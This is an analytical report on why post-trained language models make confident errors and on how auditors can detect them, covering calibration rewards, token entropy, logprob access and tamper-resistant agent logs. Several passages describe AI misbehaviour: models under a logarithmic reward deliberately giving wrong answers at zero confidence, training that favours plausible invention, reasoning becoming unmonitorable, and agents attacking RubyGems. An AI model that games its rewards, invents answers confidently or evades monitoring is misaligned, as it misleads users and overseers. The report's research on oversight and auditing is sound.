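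The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −*β*σ(−*β*Δ). Its magnitude shrinks as Δ grows but never reaches zero, so moving the two answers further apart always lowers the loss. With *β* at 0.1, the magnitude is 0.05 when Δ is 0 and about 0.002 when Δ is 40.

Suppose the question is about an obscure author and the frozen copy gives both candidate names similar, very low probabilities. The model has no knowledge that favours either name, but it can still lower the loss by scoring one far above the other. Huang and colleagues argue that it learns to do this by widening the gaps between its final raw scores, called logits, and that the wider gaps then appear on other questions too. With two candidates, a lead of 1 in the logits gives the leading candidate a probability of 73%, and a lead of 4 gives it 98%.

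One study followed a public line of models built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on example conversations, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers and rewards correct ones. The average lead of the first token grew from 1.26 to 2.02. Answers stayed about three tokens long, so their length can't explain the rise.

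The slope argument explains only part of this. It proves that the pressure never disappears, but ordinary training stops long before the gap becomes infinite. One round of DPO on an already tuned Mistral-7B raised confident errors only from 1,615 to 1,641. In the LLaMA line, the largest proportional jump in confident errors, about fourfold, came from training on example conversations, before any preference training. That stage uses the same kind of loss as pre-training, so according to the theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* it should preserve calibration, at least on questions like those in the training data. One plausible reason for the jump is that the example answers contain facts the model never learned, so it learns to name someone whether or not it has a basis for doing so.

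The last stage of training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that such a reward does nothing to discourage confident errors.

### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

A tuned model's internal states may still hold some of the information that its probabilities have lost. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on those states. In Mistral-7B, a probe near the final layer separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.81. After ten rounds of DPO, the AUROC was almost unchanged at 0.80.

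In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied this gap between internal states and answers in six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes of the models' internal states did this well, with typical AUROCs of about 0.83 for short chat messages, 0.97 for newspaper segments and above 0.99 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often close to chance.

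Post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons that used the same prompt before and after. Gemma 3 12B fell from about 0.88 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries. Qwen3 8B fell from 0.40 to 0.24 on the newspaper segments, meaning it usually rated the human texts as more AI-like than the AI ones.

"Knowledge" may be too strong a word for what the probes found. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well, so the information was available from the wording of the texts, and the models may never have learned to connect it with the question. Post-training can also help. It fixed the answers of several base models that had handled negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" poorly, even though probes could read the truth from their internal states almost perfectly.

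Laubrock also tested how strongly the models reacted to being told what share of the texts came from an AI. When the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal statistician would multiply the odds of the answer "AI" by 16. The base models multiplied them by 1.2 to 4 on average. Five of the six post-trained models multiplied them by 39 to more than 50,000. These extreme reactions are another reason for an auditor not to treat the post-trained models' probabilities as measures of evidence.

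An auditor needs access to a model's internal states to find out what it represents but doesn't show in its output. An auditor who can only send questions to a company's server can't probe those states.

### A scoring rule that makes guessing costly

Kalai and colleagues trace overconfident guessing to tests that give no credit for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined grade every answer as either right or wrong. In the philosophical essay *The Polite Liar* (2025), DeVilling similarly blames raters' preference for confident replies.

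The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions of existing tests. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so guessing pays only above the threshold. A model with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering at a threshold of 0.5, but loses 0.6 at 0.75 and 3 at 0.9. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

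Applied to OpenAI's SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, the rule reverses the ranking by accuracy. The scores are points per 100 questions.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −201 | −56 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −651 | −212 |

At thresholds of 0.5 and above, both models scored worse than a model that always declines to answer, though neither was told about these penalties before the test and both might have abstained more if they had been. The net score in Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall is right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same rule at a threshold of 0.5, so at least one current ranking already counts errors this way.

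A stated threshold also lets outsiders test a model without access to token probabilities. An auditor can ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises, and whether the answers it still gives are right often enough to meet each threshold. But the scoring rule can't make a model's confidence informative. If a model is equally confident about true and invented names, it will answer in both cases or in neither.

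### Can training restore the doubt?

Huang and colleagues tried to limit the damage by putting a ceiling on the margin. Their version of DPO replaces *β*Δ in the loss with the smaller of *β*Δ and

*M* = 3.8 × exp(−*H* / ln *V*)

where *H* is the frozen copy's entropy at the first token and *V* is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once *β*Δ reaches the ceiling, the loss is flat and training stops widening the gap. The ceiling is lower when the frozen copy was unsure.

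After eight rounds of training on the same preferences, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the method and 2,409 without it, a reduction of 35.3%. The reduction after one round was only 2.4%, as expected, because with *β* at 0.1 even the highest ceiling takes effect only when Δ reaches 38. The model already made 1,615 confident errors before this training began, so the method mostly prevented errors that repeated training would have added. The total remained far above the base model's 97.

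Repairs after training can remove confident correct answers as well as confident errors. Huang and colleagues required any method to keep at least 97% of the confident correct answers, and under that condition none of those they tried removed much more than 8% of the confident errors. With Qwen3-8B, an instruction to answer "I do not know" unless completely confident removed 75% of the confident errors but also 35% of the confident correct answers, so they rejected it. About one in four of the model's confident answers was wrong, so the instruction would remove about 19 errors and 26 correct answers from every 100. It would still be worth using if a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.58 in the scoring rule above.

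A more direct approach is to reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, its reward is

*R* = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. More generally, the best the model can do with a probability *p* of being right is to state *p*, which earns *p*². Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model also gains by finding better answers.

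If the reward uses a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier penalty, an honest attempt earns less than zero on average whenever *p*, the probability that the answer is correct, is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns exactly zero. Damani and colleagues trained models on a toy prediction task with both rewards. The model trained with the logarithmic reward soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier reward, accuracy was 34.4%, and stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 0.02 on average.

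*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that, under some rewards, practical datasets can also lead models to answer wrongly on purpose, and sets out conditions that prevent this. An auditor who sees excellent calibration should therefore always check accuracy too.

Later methods differ mainly in the source of confidence they use. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) turns the model's token probabilities into a reward, and reports better calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with no loss of accuracy. The reward in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* comes closest to addressing the problem Huang and colleagues describe. It brings correct answers to a question closer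 together and keeps wrong ones scattered, so that disagreement between repeated answers remains a useful sign of failure.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a model's pre-trained version to correct the tuned model's confidence, without changing the tuned model. This is attractive if the pre-trained model is well calibrated, but outsiders can do it only if the developer has released that model.

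No frontier developer seems to have announced that it trains with any of these rewards. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) mentions a commercial model, Jev, which TypeSafe says it trained using reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, but TypeSafe has not published the details. The much higher abstention rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests that OpenAI changed something relevant, but it does not show what.

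Even if a developer restored calibrated probabilities, users might never see them. DeVilling imagines a model that assigns 70% confidence to each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, which is perfect calibration. If every reply reads only "The answer is X", users can't tell that 30% of the answers are wrong.

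## Can an auditor tell knowledge from invention by reading the answer?

Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that nobody who sees only a model's text can reliably tell an honest answer from a plausible invention, regardless of the model's size or training. They want providers to export token probabilities along with the text. They support their case with two theorems and a set of experiments.

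### The researcher who may not exist

Suppose someone asks a model, "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In world A, Dr. Yamamoto published such a study, and an honest model reports its conclusion. In world B, no such researcher exists, and an honest model abstains.

Mason and Anand define honesty with a margin ε. If a question has an answer, an honest model gives the correct one with probability at least 1 − ε. If it has none, the model abstains with probability at least 1 − ε. Their first theorem is that if ε is below 0.5, a model whose response depends only on the question can't be honest both in a world where the question has an answer and in one where it has none.

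1. The model receives the same question in both worlds, so the probability of each possible response is also the same.
2. Honesty in world A requires the study's conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. Honesty in world B requires abstention with probability at least 1 − ε.
4. No response is both, so the two probabilities can add up to at most 1. But together they must be at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1. With ε at 0.1, they would have to add up to 1.8.

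The proof changes the world but keeps the model the same. In practice, changing the world would also change the text a model learns from, and a model would probably know of Yamamoto's study if thousands of papers cited it. If we ignored this, the same proof would show that no model can honestly name the capital of France, since we can imagine a world in which France has none. The theorem therefore matters mainly for obscure subjects, where the training text would be much the same in either world. This is a real problem, because Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, those with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month.

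The definition of honesty also leaves out reasonable replies such as "I'm 60% sure that this study exists, and if it does, it probably found X." That reply is neither a near-certain answer nor a near-certain abstention, so it fails the definition in both worlds. But a model that gives such replies can be well calibrated, and an auditor can test this by looking up the researchers.

Models can learn to put this kind of confidence into words. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state a probability after its reasoning. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy barely changed (34.5% to 35.8%). A model that stated 35.8% every time would have no average gap, but its Brier score would be 0.230. The trained model's lower score shows that its stated confidence also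 helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### A supervisor who can't afford to check

A model that can search a database may get different results in the two worlds, so the first theorem doesn't apply to it. The second theorem is about whether training could teach such a model to be honest. A supervisor rewards the model's answers but has a limited budget, *B*, for checking each one. Here is the argument for the case where the model gives a plausible conclusion for Yamamoto's study.

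1. Checking the answer costs more than *B* in both worlds, so the supervisor sees the same question and answer in each, and no verdict.
2. The reward depends only on what the supervisor sees, so it is the same in both worlds.
3. Training adjusts the model according to the reward, so the average adjustment is the same too.
4. Honesty requires the answer in world A and abstention in world B, but nothing in this training teaches the model to separate the two cases.

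Raters' usual preference for a plausible reply over an abstention then tips the training towards invention, as Mason and Anand point out.

They formalised both theorems in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. For the second theorem, Lean confirms only that the adjustments are the same, and the last step is an informal argument. That step is also doubtful, because training on other questions changes the same model. Suppose the supervisor can easily establish that hundreds of other researchers don't exist, and rewards the model for abstaining when its search finds nothing. The model may well learn to abstain about Yamamoto too.

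The theorem also assumes that the supervisor never checks the expensive answers. Suppose instead that the supervisor picks a random share *ρ* of answers and checks them whatever the cost. An answer earns *g* if it is confirmed or goes unchecked, an exposed invention loses *L*, and an abstention earns nothing. The same answer now earns *g* in world A and, on average, (1 − *ρ*)*g* − *ρL* in world B. The rewards differ however small *ρ* is, so the second step of the proof fails. Inventing an answer becomes worse than abstaining when

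*ρ* > *g*/(*g* + *L*)

If a supervisor has an average of one minute per answer and a deep check takes 30 minutes, they can check one answer in 30. To deter invention, the penalty for getting caught would then have to be more than 29 times the reward for an accepted answer. The model would also learn slowly from such rare checks. For claims that can be settled, the remaining problem is the time and effort that checking takes. Deep checks don't help with claims that nobody can settle, and it is often hard to prove that a study doesn't exist.

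Mason and Anand come close to this point. They observe that a supervisor checking a long answer for consistency has to compare its claims with each other. Ten claims form up to 45 pairs and 20 claims up to 190, so they expect supervisors to resort to sampling. They also restrict the second theorem to checks made while a system is in use, because people who prepare training data can spend as long as they like on each example. This restriction is odd because the theorem is about what training can achieve.

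Another result is that adding more judges doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous judge passed on. This doesn't apply to a judge who goes back to the original answer, looks up a source or asks the model a follow-up question, and most auditors can do at least one of these. The results therefore show only that the wording of an unchecked answer can't guarantee that the model knew what it was talking about. A test with known answers can still measure how often the model invents things.

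### 200 questions, half of them unanswerable

Mason and Anand tested instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from four open families (OLMo-3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral). Half of their 200 questions had answers. Of these, 80 covered ordinary facts and 20 covered facts that sound false, such as that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. The other 100 had no answer and were split equally among invented people and papers, invented historical events, invented citations, and things the model couldn't know, such as what is in the next room.

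The researchers also asked the four models how confident they were in their answers. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, so the models were usually more confident when making things up. Confidence was highest for plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The paper describes this test only briefly, and the choice of questions probably contributed to the result. If a test includes implausible truths and plausible falsehoods, a model that judges by plausibility will be more confident about the falsehoods.

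A confidence signal that is reliably wrong is still useful, because an auditor can reverse it. Trusting the most confident answers least would turn an AUROC of 0.28 into 0.72, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that text can't carry the information. But the auditor would first have to find out whether higher confidence goes with right or wrong answers. In the Apple model that Pandey and colleagues audited, stated confidence was no better than chance, so reversing it would not have helped.

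Mason and Anand recommend token entropy as the signal. It applies the semantic entropy formula to the probabilities of the possible next tokens. The entropy is about 0.06 if a model gives one token 99% and another 1%, and 0.69 if it gives each 50%. Across the four models, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for answer length and at most 0.70 for combinations of text features.

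This figure measures how well entropy separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not right answers from wrong ones. A model that said "I don't know" about every invented researcher would make no errors on those questions, but its replies would probably have low entropy and so count as missed cases in the AUROC. Mason and Anand acknowledge that honest refusals look like confident correct answers by this measure, and that the signal will weaken as models get better at abstaining.

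The paper is also inconsistent about whether inventions have higher or lower entropy than known facts. One chart shows an entropy of about 0.13 for a known fact and much higher values for inventions, but the caption of another chart gives inventions the lower entropy. For citations, however, the paper clearly reports that invented ones have lower entropy, because a model can easily write something like "Smith et al., 2024" without recalling a real paper. A reviewer who checked the answers with the highest entropy would therefore mostly check genuine citations. Mason and Anand propose looking citations up.

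They then measured how much a limited amount of checking improves accuracy. A reviewer checks the most suspicious 10%, 20% or 30% of answers, and the system replaces any invented answers found with abstentions. In this table, the row for random checks is calculated from the models' 24.2% error rate, and the other rows are the paper's results.

| How the reviewer picks answers | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
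|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.8% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| At random | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By token entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with citation lookup | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

If a reviewer can check 10% of the answers, about 59 of every 100 picked by entropy are wrong, compared with 34 picked by length and 24 picked at random. But even after using entropy to pick 30% of the answers for review, 9.8% of all answers are still wrong, or about 40% of the original errors.

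The comparison with length is somewhat unfair. Mason and Anand balanced the test so that, within each type of question, right and wrong answers had similar lengths. This stops methods from exploiting accidental differences in length, but it also puts the only text-based method in the table, length itself, at a disadvantage. The grading also has a weakness, because Qwen3 4B, one of the four models under test, graded many of the answers. One of the paper's authors reviewed 80 grades and agreed with 75.

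Entropy also worked to some extent on five other models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, although the researchers could see only the five most likely tokens at each step.

### Does entropy stay tied to correctness?

Mason and Anand argue that token entropy is harder to fake than text. A model calculates its probabilities and chooses its words in the same process, so they say it can't learn to combine low entropy with wrong answers under standard training. They consider it an open question whether training aimed at entropy itself could break this link.

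Even ordinary instruction tuning can make low entropy a less reliable sign that an answer is correct. The confident errors that Huang and colleagues counted are wrong answers with low entropy, and tuning made them far more common. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that instruction tuning lowered entropy on every test it used, without a matching gain in accuracy. Mistral's entropy on common-sense questions fell from 0.736 to 0.268. Llama's accuracy on easy science questions stayed at 82.2%, while its entropy fell and its stated confidence rose. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), tuned models answered more multiple-choice questions correctly than base models, but their answer probabilities were less well calibrated.

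Yet Mason and Anand got an AUROC of 0.757 from tuned models, while semantic entropy's AUROC fell to 0.51 in the tuned models that Huang and colleagues tested. Differences between the models can't explain much of this gap, because both studies used the same releases of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

The tasks probably explain more. Mason and Anand compared questions such as the capital of France with questions about people who never existed. Huang and colleagues asked only answerable questions, many of them about real but obscure subjects. It is presumably easier to notice that a name is completely unfamiliar than that a half-remembered fact is wrong.

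The two studies also measured different things. Semantic entropy compares repeated answers, while token entropy can be computed from a single answer. A tuned model may repeat the same wrong name ten times and still leave slightly more probability for other names than when it is right. Huang and colleagues found this pattern among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. Token entropy separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral-7B and 0.732 for Qwen3-8B, while agreement between repeated answers performed close to chance.

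So post-training seems to remove most of the value of repeating a question but only some of the value of token entropy. The remaining signal is still too weak for a dependable filter. To catch 95% of these confident errors, a reviewer would also have to check 85% of the confident correct answers from Mistral-7B and 76% of those from Qwen3-8B.

The kind of post-training also matters. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), reinforcement learning damaged a small Qwen3 model's well-calibrated confidence, and further training on examples restored it. In the LLaMA line that Huang and colleagues followed, training on examples instead caused the largest proportional jump in confident errors. For trivia and mathematics, though, the examples in *Know When You're Wrong* were the model's own correct answers, so they were less likely to teach it to state facts it didn't know.

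*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that token probabilities were more informative in a model family whose developers had emphasised calibration, though it compared only three families. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that, in models that reason before answering, token confidence after reinforcement learning reveals little at the start of the reasoning but helps to identify good reasoning once it is complete. It also found that after training in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own outputs, wrong reasoning could get higher confidence than correct reasoning.

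A direct test would be to run the base and tuned versions of the same models on both sets of questions, calculate both kinds of entropy, and measure how well each predicts whether an answer is right. Until then, an auditor can't assume that a result for one model or task will hold for another, and should try the signal on questions with known answers before relying on it.

### Which providers export token probabilities?

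Anyone who runs an open-weight model can calculate its token probabilities. An auditor without special access to a closed model can use only what the provider's interface returns, which for the newest models in October 2026 is often just text.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documentation describes a setting that returns the log-probability of each output token and up to 20 alternatives. It warns that support for settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, but doesn't list the models that support this one. On OpenAI's forum, a post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* says GPT-5 models return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another developer reports getting the probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off, but not when the answer had to follow a fixed data format.

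Anthropic lets developers send requests to Claude in OpenAI's format. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both probability settings as "Ignored", so an auditor who asks for probabilities this way doesn't get them. According to the same document, most unsupported settings produce no error message.

Google seemed to be moving in the other direction in July 2025, when *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that developers could get token probabilities from Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. Users have since reported that newer models don't provide them. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describes requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro suddenly failing. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports getting probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but none from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. These reports don't establish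 whether Google changed its policy or had a technical fault.

None of the three companies seems to have explained publicly why it withholds token probabilities. The extra computation is an unlikely reason, since Mason and Anand estimate that exporting token entropy adds only about 2.4%. A forum user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* suspects that OpenAI wants to hide information about its models. This is speculation, but it is plausible because probabilities reveal more about a model than its text does and could help competitors imitate it.

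The reason may also be technical. A reasoning model often reaches its answer before it starts writing the answer out, so the answer's tokens can have probabilities close to 1 even if the reasoning contained a guess. An auditor would also need the probabilities for the reasoning, and providers often don't show even the full text of that reasoning. Switching reasoning off, as the developer did with GPT-5.1 and 5.2, makes the probabilities available again, but they describe the model in a mode that many people don't use.

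## Which failure signals should be kept, and who should see them?

Token probabilities are one of several failure signals that a developer can keep, discard or show only to some people. The signals differ in which failures they reveal and in what destroys them.

| Signal | Failure it can reveal | What destroys it | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty and abstention | A guess that looks like an answer | Tests and ratings that reward guessing; products that hide the model's doubts | The user, while reading; an auditor, to compare it with known answers |
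| Token probabilities and disagreement between repeated answers | An answer with weak support in the model; an invention that changes from one attempt to the next | Post-training that pushes probability towards one answer; providers that don't export the numbers | The deploying organisation, to choose answers for review; an auditor |
| Reasoning text | A false premise, a skipped step, a misread instruction | Training that rewards good-looking reasoning; reasoning that isn't in readable words; summaries that replace the original | An auditor; the deploying organisation after an incident |
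| Records of actions, including retries, blocked attempts and fallbacks | A broken rule; a success that followed several failures | Logs that keep only the final action; early deletion; later editing | The deploying organisation and an auditor; the user needs a short version |
| Notices that a safeguard altered or replaced an answer | A gap or refusal that came from a filter | Silent replacement | The user; an auditor also needs the original answer |
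| Self-reports | Unfinished or improvised work | Training on approval; report formats with no place for what is missing | The user and the deploying organisation; an auditor, to compare them with the action record |
| Version histories and retained earlier models | A fault that arrived with an update | Unannounced updates; deletion of old models | The deploying organisation and an auditor |

A user mainly needs to decide whether to rely on an answer. An abstention or a notice that a filter removed something helps with that decision, but a list of log-probabilities for 400 tokens doesn't. The organisation that deploys the system, such as a bank or hospital, handles thousands of answers and needs signals that its software can sort and count. An auditor has to check whether the signals work at all, and needs the original signals and a sample of the cases that no signal flagged.

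The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) points out that users of OpenAI's o3 model tended to see only a sanitised summary of its reasoning. A summary may be enough for a user, but an auditor needs the original reasoning text to check what the summary leaves out. That text may not stay readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists four threats: drift away from legible English, training pressure on the reasoning, indirect effects of other training, and a shift to reasoning in internal numbers.

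### What is worth keeping?

Keeping every signal would be expensive and intrusive. A reasonable rule is to keep a signal if it distinguishes failures from successes, if nobody could recover it later, and if the expense and intrusion of keeping it are smaller than the harm from the failures it exposes.

A signal should also meet the first condition if it separates one cause of failure from another. A version number comes with every answer, right or wrong, so it can't separate the two. But if errors double in the week that a new version arrives, the version number helps explain why. Some familiar signals still don't qualify, such as the Apple model's stated confidence, which was no better than chance at identifying wrong answers.

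The cost condition can be written as

*edL* > *k* + *r*[*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*]

where *e* is again the error rate, and *d* and *f* are the shares of errors and of correct cases that the signal flags. *L* is the average loss that catching an error prevents, *k* is the cost of producing and storing the signal for one case, and *r* is the cost of reviewing a flagged case.

Suppose 1% of the emails an agent sends are faulty. A signal flags 60% of the faulty emails and 5% of the good ones, storage costs 1 cent per email, and reviewing a flagged email costs $2. For every 1,000 emails, the signal catches 6 faulty ones at a total cost of about $121, so it is worth keeping if catching one saves more than about $20 on average. If it instead flagged 26.8% of the good emails, the false-alarm rate from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, catching one would have to save about $92.

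Nobody knows *d* or *f* until someone has recorded the signal for a while and checked the outcomes. A new signal therefore needs a trial on a sample of cases before anyone decides to drop it.

Whether a signal can be recovered later depends a good deal on whether the model still exists. Anyone with the weights, the exact prompt and the answer can run the text through the model again to get the token probabilities. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, did this with stored conversations from four open models and also recovered the models' internal activations. An auditor can also collect repeated answers later by asking the question again. An organisation that keeps the model, its settings and the text therefore doesn't need to store probabilities permanently, but none of these signals can be recovered once the last copy of the model is gone.

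This is a strong argument for retaining earlier models. Storing the weights is cheap, since a trillion parameters at two bytes each take two terabytes, though keeping them secure and ready to run costs more. Retained models also let researchers compare stages of training. Huang and colleagues could not have counted how many confident errors post-training added if developers hadn't released the versions of each model from before and after it.

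Self-reports can be partly recovered, because an investigator can give a retained model the full conversation and ask whether it followed all its instructions. Greenblatt usually got a frank answer to this question.

Reasoning text is harder to replace, because a second attempt produces new reasoning that may reach the same answer in a different way. An agent's actions are even harder to replace, so someone has to record them when they happen. By the time someone investigates, a web page may have changed, a database may hold new figures, and a server that returned an error may be working again.

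### Recording what an agent did

Failures can stay hidden for months. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They mention an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems in May 2026, which independent researchers had only recently discovered when the article appeared that November. After such a delay, investigators depend on whatever records someone kept.

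Nian and colleagues set out what those records need to contain. In their office agent example, the recipient of an email reports the next day that the email disclosed information it should not have. Each of the five dimensions of auditability corresponds to a question about that email.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The recipient, the full text and the customer records the agent read |
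| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The blocked first email, the retry and the human approval |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Every field that the relevant rules depend on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The person who gave the task, the agent and tools that carried it out, and the person who approved it |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

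A record can have high coverage and low fidelity. Suppose a log lists all 100 of an agent's database calls but keeps only two of the five fields needed to reconstruct each one. Its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 40%. The auditor knows that the agent queried the database, but not what it requested or received.

Gaps in the sequence of events are harder to measure. If a log contains no approval step, there may have been no approval, or the software may not have recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase in the log, so that a missing approval is visible.

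As Nian and colleagues proved, a log can't show whether an agent followed a rule if it omits a field that the rule depends on. One missing field can affect many rules. If a company has 20 rules, 8 of which depend on approval, and the log doesn't record approval, the company can check at most 12 of them. Adding the field could make the other 8 checkable, provided the log has everything else they require. It therefore makes sense to design a log by starting with the rules and working out which fields they need.

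Nian and colleagues say this isn't a deep result, and it holds only where compliance depends on the missing field. If emails to people outside the company need approval, an internal email complies whether or not anyone approved it, so a log that records recipients but not approvals is enough to settle the case. The result also doesn't extend to rules that call for judgement, such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer". Nian and colleagues treat these as an open problem.

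The available evidence also depends on when someone looks for it. Before deployment, a developer can scan an agent's code and find, for example, that its email tool keeps no log, but the scan can't show what the agent will do. After a failure, an investigator can use only the evidence that survives. Software that intercepts the agent's actions as they happen can monitor them and create a protected record.

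Nian and colleagues' results with Aegis suggest that recording so much would slow agents down only slightly, which answers the main objection to it. Aegis is a program that checks each tool call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median, a task with 100 tool calls would lose about a second, while a language model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond once.

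Interruptions are likely to be a bigger problem. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, but it raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a harmless task with 100 calls has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. An organisation that mainly wants evidence could avoid this by recording every call and blocking only the most dangerous ones.

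Aegis also doesn't record the full chain of agents and people who delegated an action, only the component that carried it out. All of Nian and colleagues' evidence comes from tools they built themselves, and they haven't yet shown a complete audit of one deployed system.

They also tried to recover information after the logs were gone. Their method adds faint statistical patterns to each agent's writing, which an auditor with the right key can later detect. In groups of four to six agents, it traced 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. When a harder test removed every agent identifier, attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, but other methods scored at most 4.2%, which suggests a stricter measure. This method also depends on planning ahead, because the patterns have to be set up before the agents write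 anything.

Evidence integrity has four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change the log unnoticed. The second level allows additions but no deletions or reordering. At the third, each entry includes a hash of the previous one (a short fingerprint calculated from its contents), so changing one entry breaks every later link. The highest level adds digital signatures. Even this may not be enough if the company under audit holds the signing key, because it could rebuild the whole chain and sign it again. Giving an outsider the latest hash every day would expose such a change, but not an event that the company never recorded.

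### How much access does an auditor need?

A complete record doesn't help an auditor who can't see it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and activations, and lets the auditor train it further. Outside-the-box access covers surrounding material, such as training data, source code and internal test results.

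*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies chains of thought as grey-box information and logs as outside-the-box. An auditor could therefore inspect every weight in a model and still not know what a deployed agent had done. The paper also notes that outsiders often get only black-box access, which remains at the developer's discretion.

Casper and colleagues identify several problems with relying on black-box tests alone. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so rare failures can go unnoticed. The findings depend on which questions the auditor thought to ask, and a developer who knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also can't examine the system's parts separately, and so can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter that replaced its answer.

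Cen and Alur are more positive about black-box access. They consider it the necessary minimum because it gives concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, whatever is inside it. Weights or documents alone wouldn't provide that evidence. They also warn that overly broad access could harm a company's competitive position or help people exploit the system.

The 2026 experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that which failure signals to keep, and who should see them, depends on what the auditor is looking for. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it had and how much of the model it could see.

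One task was to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. For all but the smallest auditors, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The outputs already contain what the auditor needs, but it is hard to collect enough of them. The same should be true of a simple error rate, which is also an average over outputs.

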